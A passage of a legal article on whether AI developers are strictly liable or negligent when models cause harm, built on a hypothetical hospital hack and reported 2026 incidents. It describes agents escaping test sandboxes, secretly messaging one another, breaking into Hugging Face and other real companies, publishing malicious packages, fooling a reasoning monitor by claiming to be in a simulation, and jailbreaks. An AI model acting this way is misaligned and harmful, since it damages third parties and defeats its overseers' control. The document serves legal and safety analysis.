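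### Is a laboratory result the first bite?

Section 23 is about dangerous tendencies. The hospital's lawyers would compare the six break-ins to a dog's growl, but the testers had told the model to attack. Almost any large dog can bite if someone trains it and orders it to, so an attack carried out on instruction does not by itself establish a tendency.

A police dog is a closer comparison. In *Gloster v Greater Manchester Police* (2000), which Mulheron discusses, a handler slipped during a chase, and his dog got loose and bit another officer instead of the suspect. The dog obeyed as soon as the handler shouted at it to leave. The negligence claim failed, though one appeal judge remarked that people who use such dogs for security must meet a high standard of care. Someone who has only seen a dog attack on command knows that it can do serious damage, but knows much less about what it will do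 off the lead.

A propensity evaluation is closer to a dog's growl. In OpenAI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the security infrastructure around its tasks, which the tasks did not call for, much as the dog in *Flanders* threw itself at the window. The artificial setting probably would not give a developer a defense, because the New York court was willing to count a fight at the trainer's as evidence of dangerous tendencies.

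Animal shelters also have to decide what a test result means. Many of them test dogs before offering them for adoption, for example by reaching towards a dog's food bowl with an artificial hand on a stick. A shelter that saw a dog lunge at the hand would struggle to deny that it had noticed a possible symptom of a dangerous tendency, but the dog might not bite anyone in a home.

*Food-Related Aggression in Shelter Dogs* (Marder et al., 2013) compared shelter test results with owners' reports after adoption. About half of the dogs that guarded their food aggressively in the shelter also did so at home, as did about a fifth of the dogs that had passed the test. Patronek and Bradley argue in *No Better Than Flipping a Coin* (2016) that shelter tests are unlikely ever to predict dangerous behaviour reliably, partly because serious aggression is uncommon among the dogs tested.

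When dangerous dogs are rare, most of the dogs that fail a test may not be dangerous. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of 1,000 shelter dogs would go on to bite someone seriously, and that a test fails 80% of these dogs and 20% of the rest. It will fail 40 dangerous dogs and 190 others, so the chance that a dog that fails is dangerous is 40/230, or about 17%. That is still more than three times the chance for the average dog in the shelter.

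A court applying section 23 would have to decide whether a 17% risk amounts to a dangerous tendency. The cases on growling suggest that it might, because an owner who knows that a dog growls must act on that warning, even though many dogs that growl never bite.

AI developers have an advantage over shelters because they can run the same test thousands of times on the same model, while a shelter has only a few minutes with one frightened dog. But a model may behave well because it suspects it is being tested, a problem shelters don't have when they test a dog with a plastic hand.

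The developer could also reply that its safeguards had removed the tendency, but this depends on which safeguards it means. Refusal training changes the model itself, like training a dog not to snap at people, and if it works well enough there may be no abnormal tendency left. Separate filters are more like a fence, and under Lord Denman's rule the keeper of a known biter cannot rely on a fence. The 20 clean runs do not show whether training removed the tendency or filters contained it, because every safeguard was on at once. If the court treated the model as a wild animal, neither kind of safeguard would be a defence, just as training was no defence in the case of the circus elephant.

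### Other models and other harms

Developers replace their models often, so the model that attacks the hospital might be a successor to the one that failed a test. American courts generally consider what the owner knew about the individual animal. An owner who knows that one dog bites does not normally have notice that another dog in the same kennel is dangerous. In *Bard*, the court would not even let a victim rely on the known habits of bulls.

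English law is more favorable to the victim. Thompsons Solicitors' *Horse rider's incompetence is part of strict liability terms under Animals Act* describes a 2007 case in which the Court of Appeal held that it was enough for a keeper to know that horses in general tend, at certain times, to misbehave in the way that caused the injury, even if the keeper did not know that this particular horse had ever done so. By analogy, a developer that knew how its models tend to behave under pressure would meet the knowledge requirement for its latest model, even if it had never tested that model.

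Neither approach quite fits. Two copies of a model with the same weights, the numbers that training produces, are far more alike than any two dogs. If a developer serves a million customers from a million copies, it would be absurd to require separate notice of the danger in each one. A fine-tuned copy, which has been trained further, is more like the same dog after a few weeks with a new trainer. The developer's earlier test results are still some evidence of how the copy will behave, but the further training may have made it more or less dangerous.

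Whether a test of one model gives its developer knowledge of the dangers of a newly trained successor should depend on what the test found. Hacking ability has tended to carry over and grow, as it did from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, so a developer that knew its last model could break into networks would have reason to expect the same of a more capable one. Bad tendencies carry over less reliably. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the infrastructure in testing, but GPT-6 Astra never did in the same test. The earlier result would therefore have been a poor guide to the later model, though still a good reason to run the test again.

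Section 23 also requires the harm to result from the known tendency. Cooley likewise held the owner responsible for injuries "of the sort" that the dog had a habit of causing, and the South Carolina Bar says that the harm must follow directly from the animal's specific dangerous tendency. If a developer knew only that its model could hack, and a user got it to help make a pathogen, the test results for hacking would not normally establish strict liability.

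Liability depends largely on how broadly the court describes the tendency. New York's definition covers any behaviour that reflects a readiness to put others at risk, which is why a dog fight could count as evidence in a case about a bite to a person. A plaintiff might argue that the tests had revealed a general willingness to cross boundaries, of which hacking was one example. That argument would be stronger after a propensity evaluation than after a test in which the model did what testers told it to do. Some biological harms also result from hacking. If the model broke into a laboratory's network and switched off the system that contains dangerous samples, the harm would come from the same tendency that the developer knew about.

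Classifying the model as a wild animal would not necessarily make its developer liable for every harm either. Illinois Courts' *Animals* (2003), a set of jury instructions, says that even a wild animal's keeper is liable only for injuries from a dangerous propensity that is characteristic of the animal, or that the keeper has reason to know about. English law is broader. The keeper in *Behrens* was liable even though the elephant was chasing a dog rather than attacking anyone, and the Animals Act makes the keeper of a dangerous species liable for "any damage".

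### When a user gives the order

The analogy works best where the model breaks into the hospital without being told to, because the model then acts on its own tendency and the developer has put it where it could do harm.

The rule fits deliberate misuse much less well. If a user finds a jailbreak and orders the attack, the model is closer to a guard dog that a stranger has learned to command, and the danger comes mostly from the person giving the orders. Because the model is following instructions, it may have an unusual ability but no abnormal tendency.

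Under animal law, a third party's involvement does not automatically excuse the keeper. A third party broke the circus's rules by bringing the dog that provoked the elephant into the booth, and the circus still lost. Section 510 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* similarly holds a keeper strictly liable when a third person's unexpected innocent, negligent or reckless conduct helps to cause the harm. It does not mention deliberate wrongdoing, such as jailbreaking.

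A stranger's wrongdoing can defeat a negligence claim. Mulheron describes *Hole v Ross-Skinner* (2003), where someone, probably a poacher, cut a wire fence and opened a gate at night. Horses got out, and a driver hit one of them. The landowner was not liable, since even a second padlock would not reliably have kept poachers out. The developer in the hospital example would want to argue that extra safeguards would not reliably have stopped jailbreakers either. But unlike the landowner, the developer built the safeguards itself, knows that strangers are constantly trying to get past them, and can watch them doing so.

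### The keeper who never looked

In the third version of the hospital example, the developer never ran the test. Suppose that the model had an abnormal tendency to break into other systems, that this tendency caused the harm, and that the developer had no other information about it. The two animal rules then give these results for strict liability:

| What the developer did | If the model is like a domestic animal | If the model is like a wild animal |
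|---|---|---|
| Tested and found the tendency | Liable | Liable |
| Tested and missed the tendency | Not liable | Liable |
| Never tested | Not liable | Liable |

Under the domestic-animal rule, the developer that tested for the danger and found it is worse off than the one that never tested, even though they released identical models that did identical harm. Even if the careful developer used what it learned to add safeguards, they would be no defence if the model still attacked the hospital.

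In the New York City Court's *Laverty v. Hogan* (1885), the judge said that the owner of a domestic animal has no duty to find out its character before becoming well acquainted with it. The law presumed the animal's character to be good until somebody learned otherwise. That presumption is reasonable for a family with a new puppy, but harder to defend for a company that is about to offer a powerful model to the public and has the staff and equipment to examine it first.

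Not testing does not fully protect a developer. Users' complaints, earlier models or published research may give it reason to know of the danger even if it ran no tests. In New York, a court could find that it should have known. Where the victim can also sue for negligence, the developer may have to explain why it did not look for the danger.

Under the wild-animal rule, a developer gains nothing by staying ignorant of a model's dangers, but only if the court can decide what counts as wild without relying on the developer's own tests. If a model became "wild" only once its developer had rated it as critically dangerous, companies would still have a reason not to find out. The camel case suggests a better method, since the court considered evidence about camels in general, not what the zoo had believed. In an AI case, such evidence could include tests that a government institute ran after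 the harm.

The developer would have some good arguments against the label. Section 22 covers only animals in a category that people have not generally domesticated, and AI models are in everyday use in homes and offices. The animals must also be "likely" to injure people, and AI models are not obviously likely to do so in the way that a loose tiger is. The English definition would suit the plaintiff better on the likelihood of injury, because it also covers species that may rarely cause damage but are likely to cause severe damage when they do. A model that rarely breaks into computer systems, but could shut down a hospital if it did, would fit that description.

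## The rule for abnormally dangerous activities

If a court will not treat an AI model like an animal, the hospital could argue instead that the developer's activity is unusually dangerous. American courts hold a company that blasts rock with dynamite strictly liable for the harm it causes, however carefully it works. As with wild animals, the plaintiff does not have to prove what the defendant knew. But the danger must be foreseeable and remain even when people take care, and a developer's own tests may be the best evidence of both.

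### From a flooded mine to section 20

The rule goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868). A mill owner in Lancashire hired contractors to build a reservoir, and they failed to properly seal some disused mine shafts they found. When the reservoir filled, water burst through the shafts and flooded a neighbour's coal mine. The courts held the mill owner liable even though he had not been careless himself. Justice Blackburn, citing *May v Burdett*, compared him to the keeper of a dangerous animal and said that a person who brings onto his land "anything likely to do mischief if it escapes" keeps it there at his own risk. The House of Lords agreed, though Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

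The American Law Institute turned this into a rule about activities. Under section 519 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is liable for the harm it does to people, land or belongings, even if they took the utmost care. A judge decides whether an activity qualifies by weighing the six factors in section 520, which *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds* (Henson, 2024) quotes in full. Each side in the hospital case would find some support in these factors.

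| Factor in section 520 | The hospital's argument | The developer's argument |
|---|---|---|
| High degree of risk | The model broke in on 6 of 20 runs | It never broke in with its safeguards on |
| Harm likely to be great | An attack can stop a hospital from treating patients | Most break-ins do much less damage |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Attackers keep finding new jailbreaks | Good filters and monitoring stop nearly all attacks |
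| Not a matter of common usage | Only a few companies train such models | Millions of people use them |
| Inappropriate to the place | The model can reach any hospital that is online | Location means little for software |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | A hospital should not bear the cost of a general benefit | The same model helps doctors and security teams |

Section 20 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* has only two requirements:

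- **Residual danger.** The activity creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care.
- **Uncommon activity.** The activity is not in common usage.

Section 20 drops value to the community as a separate factor, so a developer in a state that follows it would find it harder to argue against strict liability by citing its model's benefits.

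Under either version, strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the activity abnormally dangerous. In *Foster v. Preston Mill* (1954), blasting frightened mother mink on a farm more than two miles away, and they killed their young. The Washington Supreme Court refused to apply strict liability because blasting is abnormally dangerous for its flying rocks and shock waves, not for frightening animals. Similarly, a court that thought an AI model abnormally dangerous because it could hack would not hold its developer strictly liable for the model's bad medical advice.

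English courts have narrowed *Rylands* instead. Since *Transco v Stockport* (2003), a claimant needs an interest in land and cannot recover for personal injury, so the injured patient could not use the rule. Lord Bingham also brought knowledge back into the English rule by requiring that the defendant recognised, or ought to have recognised, an exceptionally high risk if the thing escaped.

### The leaking tank car

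*Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990) best explains the requirement of residual danger. A chemical company loaded 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a toxic and flammable liquid, into a leased railway tank car. The car began to leak in a rail yard near Chicago, and the authorities evacuated about 3,000 people. The railroad had to spend almost $1 million on the cleanup and sued the chemical company, arguing that sending such a chemical through a city was abnormally dangerous.

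Judge Richard Posner, writing for a federal appeals court, rejected the strict liability claim. The leak came from a broken outlet on the car, not from the chemical corroding it. Proper maintenance or inspection could probably have prevented the leak, and the threat of a negligence suit already gave companies a reason to take that care. Strict liability is more useful where care is not enough, because it gives a company a reason to move, reduce or stop the activity. But Posner saw no practical way to route dangerous chemicals around every city.

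He also treated abnormal danger as a property of activities, not of substances, so shipping an extremely dangerous chemical does not automatically make the shipper strictly liable. By the same reasoning, the hospital would have to show more than that the model is dangerous. It would have to show that a specific activity, such as training the model, releasing it or running it for the public, stays dangerous even when done carefully.

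Posner distinguished *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), in which a trailer full of gasoline broke loose from a truck and exploded, destroying the evidence of what went wrong. Strict liability made more sense there because the victim's family could not be expected to prove carelessness. A developer that runs a model on its own servers usually has logs, so the hospital, like the railroad, is more likely than that family to be able to prove carelessness. This could be different if an attacker had downloaded the model and run it privately.

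### What the tests can prove

Under section 20, a court asks what a reasonable person in the developer's position could have foreseen, whether or not this particular developer knew of the danger. A developer that never tested its model therefore gains little from not knowing about a danger that rivals or a government institute had already found in similar models.

The six break-ins show that an attack on a network was foreseeable, which bears on one half of the residual-danger requirement. They do not show whether reasonable care would remove the risk, which is the other half, because the testers had turned the safeguards off. To show that, the hospital needs evidence of residual risk, meaning the risk that remains with reasonable safeguards in place. The 20 clean runs do not provide it, although they are also too few to rule out a break-in rate of nearly 14%. A red-teaming report would be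 more useful if it showed that testers regularly got past the finished safeguards and nobody could suggest better ones.

If the report did suggest a better safeguard, and the developer left it out to save money, the hospital would have a stronger negligence claim and a weaker strict liability claim. The attack would then be more like the leak from the tank car, which reasonable care could have prevented.

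The developer has a similar problem. It might argue against strict liability by saying that reasonable care makes its model safe, but the hospital would then ask why the attack happened. If it answers a negligence claim by saying that it took every reasonable precaution, that suggests such precautions were not enough. The two defences are consistent only if the remaining risk was too small to be "highly significant" and the hospital was extremely unlucky. The developer would need far more than 20 clean runs to show that.

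### The hospital attack under section 20

If the model breaks into the hospital without being told to, the danger plausibly remained even though everyone took care. The user gave it an innocent task, and the developer used the best safeguards it knew of. Whether the risk was highly significant depends on whether the court considers each task separately or all tasks together. Suppose the model breaks into an outside system once in every 10 million tasks, and users give it 10 million tasks a day. Any one task is very safe, but the developer should expect about one break-in a day.

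Driving is similar: one trip is fairly safe, but millions of trips kill many people. It is exempt from strict liability because almost everyone does it. An AI developer would want to make the same argument, and the cases support both sides. In *Klein v. Pyrodyne* (1991), a firework at a public display flew into the crowd, and the Washington Supreme Court held the company that ran the display strictly liable. Many people watch fireworks, but few put on public displays. By that reasoning, training and running the most advanced models is uncommon even if using them is not.

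Under a comment to section 520, electricity in household wires is in common usage, but high-voltage power lines are not. A court could likewise find that chatbots are in common usage but that an agent able to break into well-defended networks is not. That distinction would depend heavily on capability evaluations, since the two systems might look the same to a customer.

Deliberate misuse is harder to fit into section 20, because an attacker is not taking reasonable care. Ramakrishnan quotes a comment to the section that gives the example of guns, where the danger comes from "their improper use" rather than their sale. The developer would argue that the danger of a jailbroken model also comes from improper use.

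The hospital's best reply might be *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund* (1978). Thieves broke into an explosives storage site near Anchorage and blew it up to hide the theft. The Alaska Supreme Court held the companies responsible for the site strictly liable, partly because such a crime was not extraordinary enough to excuse them. A developer that runs its model on its own servers resembles those companies in one respect, since it still controls the model when a criminal gains access to it. A developer that publishes the model's weights has handed the model over and looks more like a gun seller.

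### The case for applying the rule

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil proposes that courts treat the creation of powerful AI systems that nobody fully understands like blasting with dynamite or keeping a tiger. Weil's main reason is that known precautions may not be good enough. A developer could use the best alignment techniques and safeguards available and still release a model that helps someone shut down a city's power grid. The responsible decision might be to wait for better safeguards, but a company that pays only when it falls below best practice has little financial reason to wait.

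Weil accepts that this would considerably extend existing law, but thinks it fits the rule's purpose and would do little damage to useful innovation. If the benefits of a new model outweigh its risks, the developer and its customers should be willing to pay for the harm it does, partly through higher prices.

Henson compares AI to nuclear power, another technology whose creators expected large benefits and did not fully understand the possible harm. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires American nuclear operators to buy insurance. If an accident costs more than one operator's policy covers, all operators contribute to a second layer of cover, up to a limit. Henson wants a similar scheme for AI, combined with strict liability for some uses. Weil rejects the cap on liability because it weakens the incentive to prevent a catastrophe, although it helps to compensate victims.

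Henson's central example is a tool that hospitals widely used to choose patients for extra care and that favoured white patients over Black ones. The existing rule is awkward for AI because a widely used tool has trouble meeting the requirement that the activity be uncommon. Henson would drop that factor and the one about place. *Indiana Harbor* also weighs against strict liability in this example, because more careful design and checking might have removed much of the bias. A hacking model is probably a better candidate for strict liability.

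Porcaro (2026), in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way*, makes a more practical argument for strict liability, under which victims could recover in full from either the company hosting the model or the user. Developers themselves describe models whose hacking abilities are growing quickly and whose guardrails are imperfect. Strict liability would spare a judge and jury from working through cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care looked like, as they would have to in a negligence trial. But the first strict liability trial might not be much simpler, because the judge would have to study the same research to decide whether care could remove the risk. Trials would become simpler only after a court had settled that question for a whole class of activity.

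### Suppliers, boundaries and lost benefits

Ramakrishnan raises several objections. The first is that courts have generally refused to apply the rule to companies that sell or distribute dangerous things, as opposed to those who use them. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), the Oregon Supreme Court refused to apply it to a gun maker because the danger must come from the activity itself, not from misuse. This is a serious obstacle when a developer gives its model to others to run, but less so when the model stays on the developer's servers and does the hacking from there.

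Dangerous abilities may also become common. In April 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that Chinese open-source models would have the hacking abilities of Anthropic's newest model within 18 months. As more developers become able to train such models, it becomes harder to call the activity uncommon. A legislature could avoid this problem by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous, as the Future of Life Institute's model bill (2026) would do for frontier models.

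A legislature would still have to decide which abilities count. Ramakrishnan compares a model that can attack critical infrastructure by itself, one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, and one that can find flaws in simple code. These abilities lie on a scale, and the sensible way to divide it is to ask how much harm each model is likely to do and what would justify releasing it, which judges already ask in negligence cases. This objection seems weaker than the others, since OpenAI and other developers already set thresholds for dangerous abilities. But those thresholds trigger extra precautions, so they can be rough in a way that would be unfair in a rule that decides who pays billions of dollars.

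Ramakrishnan's most important objection is that strict liability makes a developer pay for all the harm its model causes when it receives only part of the benefits. Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $2 billion, save other people $5 billion by helping them fix security flaws, and cause $3 billion of harm. Society would be $4 billion better off, but a strictly liable developer would lose $1 billion, so it would not release the model. Under negligence, a court could count the full $7 billion of benefits and find the release reasonable.

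Weil answers that governments should subsidise the kinds of AI development that benefit other people. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not change what the model does from day to day. Even with a large subsidy, a developer that had to pay for every misuse would have a reason to make its model refuse a question about medicine doses, or a request for code with both good and bad uses. Only a subsidy for particular answers in particular circumstances would fix that, and no government is likely to manage one.

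The disagreement depends partly on how well courts can estimate benefits. Negligence gives the right result in the example only if the court takes into account the $5 billion in benefits, which is spread over thousands of organisations that are not in the courtroom. A jury looking at an injured patient may give those benefits little weight. Strict liability avoids the need to estimate the benefits, but it also leaves them out of the decision.

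### Whether negligence covers the decision to release

Weil's case for strict liability assumes that negligence law has a gap. If a driver hits someone, the court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth taking or the car needed to be so large. Economists call the first a question of care and the second a question of activity levels. Weil's July 2026 paper, *Abnormally Dangerous Algorithms*, develops the point. According to passages that Ramakrishnan quotes, it argues that some failures come from behaviour that "current science cannot predict or prevent". A negligence claim would then fail because no court could name a precaution that the developer should have taken.

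Ramakrishnan thinks this is wrong as a matter of law. Releasing a model despite a substantial residual risk can itself be careless. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), a case about a diet drug, the Pennsylvania Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty by selling a drug it knows or should know is too dangerous for anyone to use. In *Bolton v Stone* (1951), about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid said that if people cannot play cricket somewhere without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all.

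California's jury instructions ask how a reasonably careful person would have acted. They don't separate how carefully a developer acted from whether, or how much, it should have engaged in the activity, so they are broad enough for jurors to consider both. Ramakrishnan also found no case in which an AI developer had argued that it could not have predicted or prevented its model's dangerous behaviour. Developers say that they took reasonable precautions, as OpenAI did in *Raine*. A jury might well be angered by a company that released a model it admitted it could not control.

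Ramakrishnan is more convincing about what courts can do, but Weil may be closer to the truth about what they will usually do. The plaintiff in *Bolton* lost because the risk was small. The rule in *Lance* covers a drug that nobody should take, and it would be hard to say that nobody should use a general-purpose model. Ramakrishnan also concedes that judges sometimes dismiss claims that it was negligent to make a product at all. The hospital could argue that no careful company would have released this model with this residual risk, but it would have to prove that the risk outweighed the benefits to millions of users, which strict liability would not require.

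Weil's reasoning creates a difficulty because section 20 also requires the risk to be foreseeable. If science cannot predict a behaviour, a developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen it. Evaluations help to answer this argument by showing that a model with certain abilities sometimes attacks systems it should leave alone. They may not reveal how or when a model will go wrong, but they probably make the risk foreseeable enough.

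### When testing is the dangerous activity

So far the dangerous activity has been releasing a model or running it for customers, but in 2026 several models caused harm while their developers were still testing them.

The best-known incident involved ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks that OpenAI ran on several models in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models ran with reduced safeguards, in isolated environments with no internet access but with access to an internal service that supplied software packages. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and agents stuck on tasks like these began looking for answers elsewhere.

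The agents exploited flaws in the software service to get onto the internet. They also used the service to leave messages for one another, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have the solutions. Using exposed credentials and previously unknown flaws, they broke in, ran code on dozens of its servers and took a limited amount of private data. An unreleased research model did most of this. Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join in, while others had doubts but carried on. OpenAI (2026) had earlier disclosed that the models also used accounts on four other services.

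OpenAI had a warning in late May, when an internal team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents moving through the network, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's security team made some repairs in early July, and the tests resumed. By July 8 the agents were back online, and they broke into Hugging Face a few days later. OpenAI did not connect its own models to the attack until July 20.

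The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. In August the company found a fourth, in records that the first review had missed. In all four, the company had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration meant that it did:

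- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but assumed that it was part of the exercise.
- **Claude Mythos 5** published a malicious software package in a public repository. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- **An internal research model** scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the target was real.
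- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task.

*Rylands* fits these incidents almost literally. A company kept something dangerous on its premises for its own purposes, and it escaped. The developer was itself using the model, so the objection about suppliers does not apply. There was no malicious user. Very few organisations run unreleased models with reduced safeguards, so the activity is uncommon by almost any measure.

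It is harder to say whether reasonable care would have been enough, but the companies' own reports suggest that it often would. Anthropic believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been properly isolated from the internet. It added in its July report that checking the connections in advance, or watching the logs in real time, could have helped. These failures are much like a broken outlet on a tank car, which reasonable care could also prevent. OpenAI has a better argument that care was not enough, because its models got out through a flaw nobody knew about. But it also found that a monitor it already used elsewhere would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

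These statements weaken a strict liability claim but would greatly help a negligence claim. California sued OpenAI on November 16, according to ABC News' *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards* (2026), and its case relies on failures of care. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The state sued under unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, so the court may never have to decide whether the testing was abnormally dangerous.

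Some evidence suggests otherwise. In a trial, Anthropic's new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also treated the model's claim to be in a simulation as true. Anthropic's live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident in August, also involving Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. A test that needs a live connection cannot be fully isolated, so the remaining risk in such tests may be larger.

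Strict liability might also be bad policy, because it could lead companies to run fewer tests. Tests produce knowledge that protects people outside the company, so they are a good example of the shared benefits that worry Ramakrishnan.

### Lost data and physical harm

Even if a court called testing abnormally dangerous, Hugging Face might recover nothing under the rule. Section 20 covers physical harm, which the *Restatement (Third)* defines as damage to the human body, land, buildings or tangible property. Porcaro acknowledges this problem for claims about stolen data and financial loss, though he thinks courts might extend the rule. Henson would also limit strict liability to injuries to people, land and personal property.

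Copying data does not damage the machine that holds it, so Hugging Face's losses were probably financial, as were those in other incidents that OpenAI has admitted to. Institute for Law & AI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* mentions a leak of 53 ChatGPT users' images and a break-in at a non-public Australian government health portal. These incidents invaded people's privacy, and the victims may have other claims, but neither damaged anyone's property.

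Whether deleting data counts as physical harm is less clear. Anthropic says that in the Opus 4.7 incident, the model downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Courts have disagreed about similar losses in insurance cases. In *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000), a federal court in Arizona treated the loss of programming after a power cut as physical damage. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software are not tangible property. Both decisions interpreted insurance policies, so neither settles how a court would rule in a tort case.

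The hospital and its patient don't have this difficulty, because the attack destroyed equipment and injured someone. If the agents that looked for answers at Hugging Face had disabled a hospital's machines on the way, that harm would also have qualified. The rule may therefore treat two equally reckless tests very differently, depending on which systems the model happened to reach.

Weil proposes letting courts award punitive damages for near misses, where the actual harm is small but could easily have been enormous. The damages would be based on the catastrophe that the developer risked and could never have paid for. If there were 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the awards could cover a harm 1,000 times larger than the most that insurance would pay, but with 10 near misses, the harm covered could be only 10 times larger. OpenAI has itself called the Hugging Face incident a "warning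 shot". But the proposal would require a court to estimate the size and probability of a disaster that has never happened, and one incident provides very little evidence for that.

### What the next tester can foresee

A developer can no longer argue, as it could before July 2026, that nobody expected a model to break out of a test and attack a stranger. Foreseeability does not depend on which company had the accident, so OpenAI's report is evidence against any developer that later runs a similar test. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. allege that, after the Hugging Face attack, companies were investigating thousands of autonomous attacks and similar events, including an attempt to hack a university's digital library. If even a small part of that is true, the general danger is well known.

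Newer models have not removed this risk. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Each time the newer models did so, they had first correctly stated that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% figure may not carry over to the real world. It still gives developers little reason to assume that the next model will stay inside its test environment.

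Other developers can also learn from the same reports how to prevent an escape, because both companies listed what went wrong. A tester that now leaves an internet connection open, or ignores an alert about agents using a message board, will look careless. Its victims could win a negligence claim without relying on strict liability.

The case would be harder if a developer had learned all this, isolated its test machines, watched them in real time and stopped the run at the first alert, but the model still got out and damaged a hospital. A negligence claim would probably fail. Unlike the railroad in *Indiana Harbor*, the victims would then have good evidence that care was not enough.

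## Negligence, product defects and punitive damages

Even if a court rejects both kinds of strict liability, the hospital and its patient can argue that the developer was careless or that its model was defective. Most AI cases will probably depend on these claims. Test results matter to both, because what a company must do about a danger depends largely on how likely it thinks the danger is, or should think it is.

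### How a finding changes reasonable care

In *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a barge with nobody on board broke loose in New York Harbor and sank. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner who omits a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). Jurors rarely hear of this formula, and they may dislike a company that applies it to hospital patients, but it shows how finding a dangerous capability in testing can change which precautions the law requires.

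Suppose that an extra safeguard costs $5 million and would remove 90% of the risk of a $500 million loss from attacks on hospitals.

| | Before the test | After the test |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of the loss | 0.1% | 2% |
| Expected loss | $0.5 million | $10 million |
| Expected saving from the safeguard | $0.45 million | $9 million |
| Cost of the safeguard | $5 million | $5 million |
| May the developer leave it out? | Yes | No |

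Both columns assume the same safeguard at the same price. The answer changes at a risk of about 1.1%, where 90% of the expected loss equals $5 million.

The 2% combines the test result with the developer's estimate of how likely an attack is. Before the test, the developer might have assumed a 10% chance that someone would get past its safeguards and send the model against a hospital, and a 1% chance that the model would then succeed, for a combined probability of 0.1%. After seeing six break-ins in 20 runs, it might raise the second figure to 20%, assuming that real hospitals are somewhat better defended than the practice network. The combined probability would then be 2%. The test was run with the safeguards off, so it provides no evidence about the 10%, and the two sides' experts would probably spend much of the trial arguing about that figure.

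If the developer pays for the safeguard, the remaining risk is 0.2% and the expected loss is $1 million. A further safeguard that cost $2 million and halved this risk would reduce the expected loss by only $0.5 million, so the developer could reasonably leave it out. If the attack happened anyway, the developer would not have been negligent, at least by this calculation. By contrast, the keeper of a dog that is known to bite is liable when it bites someone, even if the keeper built a good fence.

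Courts normally judge care by what a reasonable person would do, but under section 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* they also take into account any unusual knowledge or skill the defendant has. (Section 12 of the *Second* is unrelated and defines "reason to know".) A developer that has seen the six break-ins therefore has to be as careful as a reasonable company that has seen them, even if none of its rivals suspects that such models can do this.

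Choi (2024) writes in *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* that the law would not expect a reasonable AI modeller to use cutting-edge research that is not yet well established in practice. That seems right for a small company that has never heard of a new attack or the defence against it, but it is a much weaker excuse for the laboratory that discovered them.

Choi also suggests that courts might do better to judge AI developers by the customs of their field, as they judge doctors, because AI practices change quickly and experts disagree about them. A developer could then defend itself by showing that other developers had released models with similar test results and safeguards. But only a few companies train the most advanced models, so the defendant and its closest competitors would be setting the standard. In ordinary negligence cases, custom is evidence of reasonable care but does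 not settle the question. Judge Hand held in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932) that tugboat owners should have provided radios to receive storm warnings, although most of the industry did not.

### When failing to test is negligent

The same formula applies to the test itself. Suppose that before testing, the developer thinks there is a 4% chance that its model is dangerous, with a 2% risk of causing the $500 million loss, and a 96% chance that it is safer, with a 0.02% risk. The average risk is about 0.1%, so the $5 million safeguard doesn't look worthwhile.

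A reliable test would show which kind of model the developer has. If the model turned out to be dangerous, the developer would spend $5 million on the safeguard to avoid an expected loss of $9 million, a gain of $4 million. Since there is a 4% chance that the model is dangerous, the test is worth $160,000. A developer that refused to spend $50,000 on it would be careless, even though leaving out the safeguard was reasonable given what it knew.

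Courts have reached much the same conclusion about manufacturers. In *Borel v. Fibreboard* (1973), an insulation worker with asbestosis and mesothelioma sued companies that made asbestos products. A federal appeals court held that a manufacturer must have the knowledge and skill of an expert in its field, keep up with scientific discoveries, and do as much research as the danger calls for. There was evidence that none of the companies had ever tested its products' effects on insulation workers. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, quotes a later court's explanation that a manufacturer must test its design adequately to decide whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

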